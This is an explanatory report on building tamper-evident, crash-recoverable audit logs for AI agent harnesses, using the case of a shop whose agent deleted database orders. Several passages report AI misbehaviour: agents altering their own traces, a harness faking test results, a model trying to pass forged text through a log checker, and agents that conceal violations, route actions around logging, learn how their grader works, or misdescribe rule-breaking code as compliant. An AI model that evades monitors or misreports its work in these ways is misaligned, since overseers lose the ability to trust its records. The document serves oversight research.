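In *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, Blass and Noubir (2019) instead make lost records recoverable. They store the journal as a table of cells and use an operation called XOR to combine each encrypted record with the contents of several cells. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and applying the same string twice cancels it out. If a cell contains R XOR A XOR B, anyone who knows R and B can work out A.

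Blass and Noubir (2021) describe the steps in a patent, *Secure and encrypted logging systems and methods with data recovery*. The program first fills every cell with pseudo-random numbers that the verifier can recompute. It then adds each record to cells it selects with a changing key, along with a tag that lets the verifier recognise damaged cells. After a crash or a break-in, the verifier recovers the records by solving a system of equations over the undamaged cells.

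With five cells per record, the table is only 12% larger than the records alone, and the verifier can restore up to √n lost records from a journal of n, or 1,000 from a journal of a million. It can do this whether a crash or an intruder removed them, so within that limit the auditor no longer has to tell the two apart.

The limit is low for a busy machine, though. Restoring 15,000 records, the estimate for the desktop computer, would require a journal of 225 million records. The design also suits an agent's journal poorly, because the table has a fixed capacity and every cell must be big enough for the longest permitted record, so a two-word record such as "call sent" would take up as much space as a model's full input. No code can restore a record if none of its cells reached the disk.

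### An intruder who watches the log

SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the file only once. Avizheh and colleagues consider an insider who can read it after every new record and can therefore recognise an earlier version and later restore it. SLiC doesn't detect this, because the earlier version was valid when the program wrote it.

They show that a verifier whose only advantage is a secret key cannot succeed against such an insider. If the insider can watch the machine's keys as well as its log, they can restore an earlier state, and nothing on the machine will distinguish it from the result of a real crash at that time. The machine therefore needs a small protected memory for its current keys, for example in a hardware security module, that the insider cannot read during normal operation. Their scheme remains secure even if this memory becomes readable after the break-in. Protected memory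 does not make the older schemes secure, because an intruder can erase the key and the verifier cannot rule out that a crash erased it.

Their solution uses two keys. One changes with every record, as in earlier schemes. The other, the slow key, changes on average once in m records, at points an outsider cannot predict. A crash can destroy a key only while the machine is replacing it, so a crash rarely destroys the slow key. A verifier who finds the slow key missing therefore has good reason to suspect tampering. If it is present, it shows roughly how far the journal had got.

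Suppose the journal ends at record 1,000 and cs is 50. The verifier recomputes every slow key from the starting value. After a genuine crash, the memory should contain either the slow key that was current at record 1,000 or one that came into use between records 1,001 and 1,050. A later key means that more records are missing than a crash can explain.

Suppose the journal had in fact reached record 1,100. A crash could account for the loss of 50 records, but not for the other 50. The deletion escapes notice only if the slow key happened not to change during those other records. If there are ℓ of them, the probability is

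(1 − 1/m)^ℓ

With m = 50 and ℓ = 50, this is 36%. If 200 records were missing beyond those a crash could explain, it would be 1.8%. The bound that Avizheh and colleagues publish is smaller, by half in this example, because they treat every key possible at that point as equally likely to be the one in memory.

A smaller m makes deletions easier to detect, but also makes an honest crash more likely to destroy the slow key and raise a false alarm. The paper suggests using several slow keys that change at different rates, since a crash would rarely destroy all of them at once. Random timing can also leave a slow key unchanged for much longer than m records. In the paper's tests, with m at about 16,000, the key once stayed the same for 80,000 records. If the key instead changes exactly once in every block of m records, an attacker can't delete more than cs + m records undetected without breaking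 the cryptography.

The measured times are short for an agent. The table shows how long it took Avizheh and colleagues' system to write about a million (2²⁰) records of 160 characters each.

| Method | Desktop computer | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Two keys | 40 seconds | 324 seconds |
| SLiC | 95 seconds | 790 seconds |

On the desktop computer, the two-key scheme takes about 39 microseconds per record, and checking the finished file takes slightly less time than writing it. The ratio between the two schemes is less certain than it appears in the table, because SLiC's speed varies widely between implementations. Van der Veeken quotes Blass and Noubir's figure of 30 records a second on an older Raspberry Pi, while the version in the table reached about 1,300 on a newer one.

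### Ways to shrink the window

A small cs helps an auditor more than a clever scheme that tolerates a large one. Keeping it small is hard on a general-purpose server, which can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Such servers usually collect entries in memory and save them in batches, often tens of seconds apart. An agent makes only a few tool calls a minute, so its harness can save entries sooner.

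The most useful step is to force each record to disk before acting on it. A crash can then lose only the record that the harness is writing. If the last record is number 1,000, only records 1,000 and 1,001 are in doubt. Someone can still delete a record after it reaches the disk, but a crash no longer explains the loss of several records, provided that the drive has actually saved what it reports as saved.

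van der Veeken builds a whole defence on this condition. The newest record carries a special seal, and when the next record arrives, the program replaces that seal with one that links the two. If a crash can disturb only the write in progress, it can leave the end of the journal in just five states, and the verifier treats any other ending as tampering. The argument has a gap, because one of the five states is a final record with no seal at all. The proof considers an intruder who forges a new seal, but does not explain how a verifier would know that a crash, and not a person, had removed the old one.

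Ahmad and colleagues measured how much saving records before acting slows a machine. Their system, HARDLOG, saves all waiting log entries to a separate protected device before the machine performs a critical operation, such as starting a program or changing permissions. All other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Across eight ordinary programs, HARDLOG slowed the machine by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system, which makes no such guarantee.

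| Operation | Delay |
|---|---|
| Sending one 512-byte block to a drive | 19 to 90 microseconds |
| Saving 1 MB of waiting entries to HARDLOG's device | 5.9 milliseconds |
| Saving 1 MB to a write-once USB drive | 128 milliseconds |

Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, and the harness saves a megabyte before each call and another after it. HARDLOG's device would add 1.2 seconds to the run, and the write-once drive would add about 26 seconds. The model would probably need several minutes to produce the calls.

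The harness can also send each record's number and fingerprint to an outside party and wait for an acknowledgement before it acts. If the outside party has acknowledged record 1,060, a crash alone cannot explain a journal that ends at 1,000 with a cs of 50. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent audit log with the necessary parts: consecutively numbered records, a program that checks for gaps, and a function that supplies the latest fingerprint for deposit elsewhere. Waiting adds a network round trip to each action, typically tens of milliseconds. An unreachable outside party is a bigger problem, because the harness then has to stop the agent or let it continue without acknowledgements.

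Heartbeat records help when the agent is idle. If the harness writes and saves one every ten seconds, the journal should end no more than about ten seconds before the machine stopped. Suppose the last record is from 14:03, but another server's log shows that the machine was still running at 14:40. About 220 heartbeats are missing, and a crash could have destroyed only one. The auditor would still have to rule out the possibility that the harness froze while the machine kept running. Heartbeats do not delay the agent, and at this rate they add 8,640 short records a day.

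Finally, the harness should record every restart, including the number of the last intact record and a copy of any damaged data after it. It should also skip any numbers that may already have been used, so that two different records can never share one. With a cs of 50 and a last intact record numbered 1,000, the next record should be number 1,051. If the crash destroyed the current key, the harness has to get a new one from the trusted machine that holds the starting key. That machine then has its own note of the restart, which an auditor can compare with the journal. An auditor can use a long list of restarts to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that anyone caused them.

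### Why the shop's journal ends at record 4

The auditor wanted to know whether the harness wrote nothing after "call sent", the crash destroyed a later record, or somebody removed one. All three explanations fit the four records, because the records have no seals, the harness did not force them to disk, and nobody outside the shop acknowledged their numbers.

The answer would be narrower if the harness had saved each record before acting. Records 4 and 5 would then be in doubt. The crash could have erased a fifth record containing the database's response, but not a sixth, because the harness would have saved the fifth before writing the sixth. Any further tool call through the harness would therefore have left a record that could be missing only if it had been deleted or if the drive had reported a save it hadn't completed.

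Acknowledgements would have helped most. If the outside party had last acknowledged record 6, two saved records would be missing and the auditor could rule out an ordinary crash. If it had last acknowledged record 4, and the harness never acts without an acknowledgement, then the agent made no later call through the harness. A program the agent had started earlier could still have kept running.

### What the journal still proves

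How much a journal proves after a failure depends on when the harness wrote each record. The table assumes that the harness changes its key after every record and erases the old one, and that someone other than the shop holds the starting key.

| Records | If a record is present and passes its check | If a record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed well before the failure | The harness wrote it, and nobody has changed it since | Somebody removed it or the disk is faulty; a crash is not enough |
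| In the doubtful window | The same | Nothing follows, because a crash could have destroyed it |
| Written after a possible intrusion | Whoever controlled the machine could have written it | Nothing follows |

An auditor can still use records from after a possible intrusion as leads and confirm them with evidence from elsewhere. If nobody knows where the untrustworthy part of an agent's journal begins, the cautious choice is to assume it begins at the first tool call that could have given the agent access to the harness's keys.

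That choice would favour the shop's journal if the harness had sealed it. As far as the records show, the deletion was the agent's first call. If the harness had replaced its key after record 4 and before sending the call, all four records would predate the agent's first action, and the agent could not have forged them later. They would reliably establish the task, the proposed command and the approval as the harness recorded them.

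Even then, the journal could not support the shop's claim that the agent deleted orders only in the test database, even with all its seals intact. Zhao proves that the harness can leave out an action without changing the signatures on the other records or any checkpoint of those records kept by an outside party. To support the claim, the shop needs a record from another source that would have shown a production deletion if one had happened.

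## Who writes the journal and who holds a copy

The shop could get a second record from several places. A recorder captures only the actions that pass it, so its position determines which actions it can miss. Its administrators can usually alter its records.

### Four positions for a recorder

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The model's input, the proposed calls, the approvals and the results | Actions of programs that the agent has started, and anything the harness drops or misreports | The harness, the machine's administrators and often the agent |
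| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each call's arguments, the policy decision and, if the gateway forwards calls, the response | Calls that take another route, and the separate steps of a script | The gateway's administrators |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed and network connections | The task, the approval, the content of encrypted traffic and the effects on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that has them |
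| The service acted upon | The requests that arrived and the changes they made | Requests that never arrived, actions elsewhere, the task and the approval | The service's administrators |

Only the harness has the task, the model's full input and the approval together, so an auditor will usually want its journal. But the harness is also the journal writer most exposed to the agent. Researchers reported in September 2026 that agents with full access to their machine could usually alter their own traces.

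An agent without administrator rights can't normally change the operating system's records. In the shop, these could have included the network address the harness connected to. The address would identify the database if production and test ran on separate servers, but not if they shared one. However, the crash that stopped the machine would also have stopped the operating system from recording, and the newest entries might have been lost.

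A gateway on another machine keeps running when the agent's machine stops. It can also hold the database passwords, so that the agent can reach the databases only through the gateway, and the gateway can identify which database each call will reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on protected hardware that issues a signed statement of which program is running, though they have not built this. The statement would let an outsider check that the shop had not swapped in a version that skips some calls.

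The service that an agent acts on has the best evidence of the action's effect. For the deletion, that evidence is the database's own log. The company that provides the model may also hold a copy of every request and response. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that each matched their own outside record byte for byte. The shop's provider might therefore still have the proposed deletion and the settings file the model had read, although it would not know whether the deletion ran.

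If the same administrator runs the shop's agent and its databases, that person can alter the journal and the database logs to agree, so the two are not independent records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit based on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence" and proposes grading an audit's independence by who conducts it, which AI models the auditor relies on and where the evidence comes from.

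### Comparing two records

The shop's agent may have sent only one deletion, to the test database, or it may also have sent one to production, which the harness left out of the journal. The journal is the same in both cases, so no rule that reads only the journal can confirm the shop's claim in the first case and reject it in the second. Zhao proved that the signatures would match too, so the auditor needs a record that would differ between the two cases.

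Suppose that a gateway had kept such a record:

| Time | Gateway's log | Harness's journal |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:06 | Deletion sent to the test database | "Call sent" |
| 14:03:07 | Deletion sent to the production database | No record |

The auditor checks that every call in the journal appears in the gateway's log, which tests whether the recorded actions happened. The auditor also checks that every call in the gateway's log appears in the journal, which tests whether the journal is complete. Here the journal passes the first check and fails the second.

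The second call falls within the doubtful window before the crash, so the missing entry does not show that anyone hid it. The agent may not even have sent the call. In an example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway lists four. People also use the agent's mail account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email, as well as which account.

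The two records also need a common identifier for each action. Without one, the auditor could mistake a client library's silent retries for unrecorded actions.

Even if the two records matched and showed no production deletion, they would support the shop's claim only if every route to the databases passed through the gateway. If the agent had another route, a deletion made that way could be missing from both records.

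Comparing records can also help check approvals. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent emails a document after its chat interface records a user's confirmation. The company's rules require an approved permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. The server's log contains no such permission, so if the log is complete, the email broke the rules. The harness wrote the shop's record 3, which makes it similar to the chat confirmation. A separate server could have recorded who approved the deletion and for which database, though not what that person understood.

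Dai and colleagues tested how well comparing journals with a separate record finds false ones. Their recorder ran outside the harness and logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs and file changes on the machine. A program then compared this record with the journal in both directions. In 84 runs with rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. People who had only the journals did much worse on a different set. By majority vote of three readers, they flagged 37% of the altered journals and 10% of the unaltered ones.

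The method needs some tuning for each harness. On another set of 115 journals, the program found 109 alterations but also flagged 37 unaltered journals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so it was missing from the traffic log. After the researchers added this and similar cases to a list of harmless differences, only one false alarm remained. Because they had already seen the journals when they made these additions, the 37 false alarms are a fairer guide to a first attempt with a new harness.

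They also tried a harder deception, in which the harness changed a failed test to a passed one before the model or the journal received the result. The traffic log then contained the same false result as the journal. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An auditor who expects the harness to falsify results should therefore want evidence of what programs did as well as what the model received.

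In a final test, another model had the comparison rules and tried to add false text that the program would accept. The program never accepted newly written text, but it accepted repeats of a genuine sentence in all 35 attempts, because it checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

### The aiAuthZ gateway

*aiAuthZ*, published in July 2026, describes a gateway that keeps its keys, policy and log on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. Users sign each message with a secret key. The signature covers the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once, so nobody can replay an old message. When the agent requests a tool, the gateway looks up who sent the latest verified message in the session. It checks that person's role, the call's arguments and a rate limit, then returns "allow" or "deny"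 and logs the decision.

In tests with 15 models and eight attack scenarios, no dangerous call got past the gateway. This result was almost certain, because the policy denied the dangerous tools to the simulated user. In a more revealing test, two harnesses still had their own command-line, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. The paper therefore adds a program that looks for such tools, a network configuration that makes the gateway the only way out, and a store that releases passwords only for authorised calls.

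The log is a hash-chained database table, and the gateway supplies the table's latest hash so that it can be stored elsewhere. The gateway's developer acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the whole table, and that only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere would then reveal the change.

By default, the gateway decides whether a call may run but does not run it. Its log could therefore show that the shop's deletion was permitted, but not that it happened. A setting that makes the gateway forward permitted calls would give the auditor more evidence. The policy might not have stopped the deletion, because it does not protect against destructive actions by an authorised user. The shop would have needed a rule restricting which database the agent could reach.

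The gateway also holds each user's signing key, so it could have forged an employee's signature. That makes its log weaker evidence to an insurer who suspects the shop.

### Erasing contents without breaking the chain

A journal may contain customers' addresses that the shop later has to delete, and deleting an ordinary row would break the hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by computing each row's hash from the decision and a fingerprint of the content, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. Every hash still verifies, and an auditor can see that the gateway allowed or denied a call but can no longer read the message or the arguments.

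The remaining fingerprint can still confirm a guess at a predictable text, and the gateway can't clear copies that survive in backups.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's encryption key achieves nothing while the key for its whole epoch exists, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute the event's key. The operator has to destroy or replace the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European data protection law, partly because the remaining metadata may still identify someone.

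Erasure also limits later investigations. If the shop erased the misleading settings file after a month, an auditor arriving in the second month couldn't tell from the journal alone what had misled the agent.

### Ledger tables in databases

Some databases can build the hash chain themselves. Microsoft's SQL Ledger, a feature of SQL Server and Azure SQL, hashes the transactions that change its ledger tables and groups them into blocks. According to Microsoft's overview, each block's hash also depends on the previous block. The latest block's hash, called the database digest, represents the state of all the ledger tables when the database created that block.

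To verify the tables, the database recomputes the hashes from its current contents and compares them with earlier digests. If those digests were in the same database, an administrator who altered an order could recompute the hashes and replace the digests too. Microsoft's instructions therefore require storing the digests where neither attackers nor highly privileged database users can change them.

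The database can upload a digest automatically every 30 seconds if there have been new transactions. The digests can go to ordinary file storage in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with a policy against changes that the customer must lock, or to Azure Confidential Ledger, which gives stronger protection against privileged administrators. A customer can also generate digests by hand and save them to a write-once device.

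An administrator could also try to undo a change by restoring an old backup. SQL Ledger labels its digests with the database's creation time, which changes with each restoration, so an auditor can see when someone restored the database and how far back. If the database copies its data to another region, SQL Ledger issues digests only for data that has already arrived there, so that a regional failure can't leave a digest for transactions that no longer exist. This delays digests for the newest transactions.

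Digests do not help if nobody checks them. Microsoft warned in January 2026 that many customers create ledger tables but never run the verification.

Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) similarly stored transactions in blocks and issued a digest of the history as an output file, with a single organisation acting as the trusted authority, according to TechTarget. Amazon closed it on 31 July 2025, according to AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*. AWS's *Migrate an Amazon QLDB Ledger to Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL* recommends Aurora for customers who need a trustworthy audit of data changes. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, objects that Aurora doesn't offer cryptographic verification. Vanhove works for Microsoft, which sells a competing product, but the objection matters to anyone who chose QLDB for its digests.

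A customer who kept QLDB digests but not the underlying records now has nothing to check the digests against. An agent's journal may have to outlast the company that hosts it, so the shop should export the records, the hashes and the instructions for checking them in a form that works without the original service.

### What each kind of anchor assumes

An anchor is only a few dozen bytes, but it has to be somewhere the shop can't quietly replace it.

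Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents existing data from being changed or deleted for a set period. The auditor has to trust whoever enforces this and check that nobody at the shop can shorten the period or close the account. A device on the shop's premises also needs physical protection, since an administrator who can't edit its data may still be able to remove the device.

A timestamping authority receives a hash of the journal, adds the time and signs both. If its clock is right and its key is safe, the signature proves that the journal existed in that form by that time. Dai and colleagues used a public service of this kind for their outside record. But the authority never sees the journal and doesn't check whether the shop has already timestamped another version, so the shop could have both versions stamped and later show only the one it prefers.

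A transparency log is a public Merkle tree of submitted hashes, and anyone can ask its operator for inclusion and consistency proofs. The operator could still show different trees to different people. To prevent this, some logs have witnesses, independent organisations that sign the root of the tree. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. Auditors then have to trust that enough witnesses are honest and don't collude with the operator.

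A public blockchain keeps copies of its entries on many computers run by different people. The auditor assumes that the chain will keep running and that its participants will not reverse an accepted entry. Ethereum has cheaper secondary networks, called layer 2s, that bundle transactions and settle them on the main chain. Many rely on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator refuses an anchor, the shop can usually submit it through the main chain instead, but the shop's newest records have no anchor until it does.

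Software on the machine can advance a hardware counter but can't set it back. The harness advances the counter for each record and has the hardware sign the new value with the record's fingerprint. If the shop restores a backup that ends at record 4 while the counter stands at 6, an auditor can tell that two later records are missing, or one if a crash interrupted the harness after it had advanced the counter. The auditor can't learn from the counter what the missing records contained. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer and know which chip the harness was using, because otherwise the shop could substitute a new one. Some chips limit how often a counter can advance, to keep its memory from wearing out.

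Protected hardware can guard the logging program as well as the counter. *SGX-Log* (Karande, Bauman and colleagues, 2017) runs the sensitive parts of a logging program inside an enclave, an area of memory that Intel processors protect even from the operating system. An intruder with full control of the rest of the machine could not read the keys or change the code. But the intruder could still delete the log files, so the system sends copies to other machines. Karande and colleagues also assume that programs send valid messages to the logger, which a dishonest harness might not do.

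### How two readers discover different versions

Suppose the shop gives its insurer a journal in which record 3 is "approved" and gives a customer's lawyer one in which it is "refused". The insurer would conclude that the shop's employee had made a mistake, while the lawyer would conclude that the agent had ignored a human. The shop has built a valid hash chain and Merkle tree for each version, so neither reader alone can detect the deception.

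If the insurer and the lawyer each hold a journal with four records, they only need to compare roots, since different roots mean different journals. If the insurer received its copy after record 4 and the lawyer after record 8, their roots should differ even if the shop kept only one journal. They then ask the shop for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce for two conflicting versions. If the shop also signed both roots, they can show the signatures to a court as evidence that it kept two journals.

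This requires the two readers to know about each other and exchange roots, but witnesses remove that requirement. Suppose readers accept a root only if four of five agreed witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the shop could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both. An honest witness would refuse to sign the second root, because its tree does not extend the first.

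With a public blockchain, both readers look in the same place. In the Agent Flight Recorder's design, each anchor includes the epoch number and the sender's identity. If the shop publishes two anchors for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. The readers still have to agree on which identity belongs to the shop, because otherwise the shop could publish each version under a different identity.

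### The price of an anchor and the case for a simpler one

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways to anchor a journal, including having no anchor at all:

| Mechanism | What the auditor must trust | What the parties must agree on in advance | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The journal's operator | Not applicable | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose signature to accept | Negligible |
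| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Nothing about where to anchor | Medium |

They published 100 anchors on a test network and measured the computation each required. From this they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events, with one anchor per 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a layer 2 network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain. Both figures depend on assumed fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency.

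| Events per anchor | Time between anchors at one event per second | Layer 2 cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

An intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite the records made since the last anchor, so the time between anchors matters more than the number of events. An agent that produced four events a minute would take 25 minutes to produce 100, so the shop would do better to anchor at fixed intervals. By the same estimate, each anchor costs about a quarter of a cent, so anchoring every minute would cost about $3.30 a day.

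A blockchain may be unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They did not test their blockchain against working versions of the alternatives.

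The objection is convincing for most of the shop's needs. If the shop is worried about an intruder or a misbehaving agent, it can store its hashes in an account that neither can reach. If the insurer doesn't trust the shop, the shop can email the insurer the latest hash every minute, so the insurer holds the anchor itself. A public anchor becomes useful when the person who doubts the journal is someone nobody had foreseen, such as a customer who discovers a year later that an order has disappeared.

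A blockchain stores only the journal's hash, so someone still has to keep a copy of the journal itself. If the shop loses the journal, the anchor proves that a journal existed but can't restore any records. An outsider would also have to watch for late anchors, because the shop could delay them whenever it wanted time to edit.

### Agents that expect an audit

Outside copies may also affect what an agent does if it knows that somebody might check. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that can break the rules and spend effort hiding the evidence. The organisation that trains the agent chooses how often to audit and how severely to penalise violations. More frequent audits deter some violations, but the agents that still break the rules hide their actions better, so the chance of catching them can fall.

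An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent scores 0 for following the rules and 10 for breaking them, but loses 50 if an audit finds evidence of the violation. Concealing the violation lowers its score by 4 and reduces the chance that an audit finds evidence to 20%.

| Chance of an audit | The agent's best choice | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Break the rules openly | 8% |
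| 20% | Break the rules and conceal it | 4% |
| Over 60% | Follow the rules | No violation |

If the organisation looked only at how many violations its audits found, it might think that moving from 8% to 20% had improved the agent's behaviour. A larger penalty can replace frequent audits. With a penalty of 3,000, an audit rate just above 1% would deter this agent.

That solution depends on some evidence surviving. If the agent could erase all the evidence and lose only the same 4 in payoff, it would still gain 6 overall by breaking the rules, whatever the penalty or audit rate. Gans and Holden conclude that the organisation would then have to make concealment harder or breaking the rules less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution. An outside copy of the journal makes concealment harder, but only for actions that reach the outside recorder.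 In their model, an agent can conceal an action by routing it through a part of the system with less logging.

Rare audits with large penalties also fail if the agent can find out beforehand whether it will be audited. A larger penalty gives the agent more to gain from finding out, which limits how far raising the penalty can reduce the need for audits.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July attack on Hugging Face, where the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it. They attribute the failure to the penalty and the timing of the check. An agent expected to lose at most its credit for the task, and it had little credit to lose if it couldn't solve the task honestly. The grader was also fixed in advance, so agents had a reason to learn how it worked. Their explanation is theoretical, and the model does not estimate how often deployed agents would behave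 this way.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a related result with a model of training. When an agent is not confident that it can solve a task honestly, penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can replace open cheating with concealed cheating. This happens if concealed cheating leaves the agent better off than either penalised open cheating or honest work. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding an honest report that the task can't be solved, does not always have this effect.

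Agents can also conceal their actions without altering a log. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes experiments in which agents could not alter their logs but described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of their reports.
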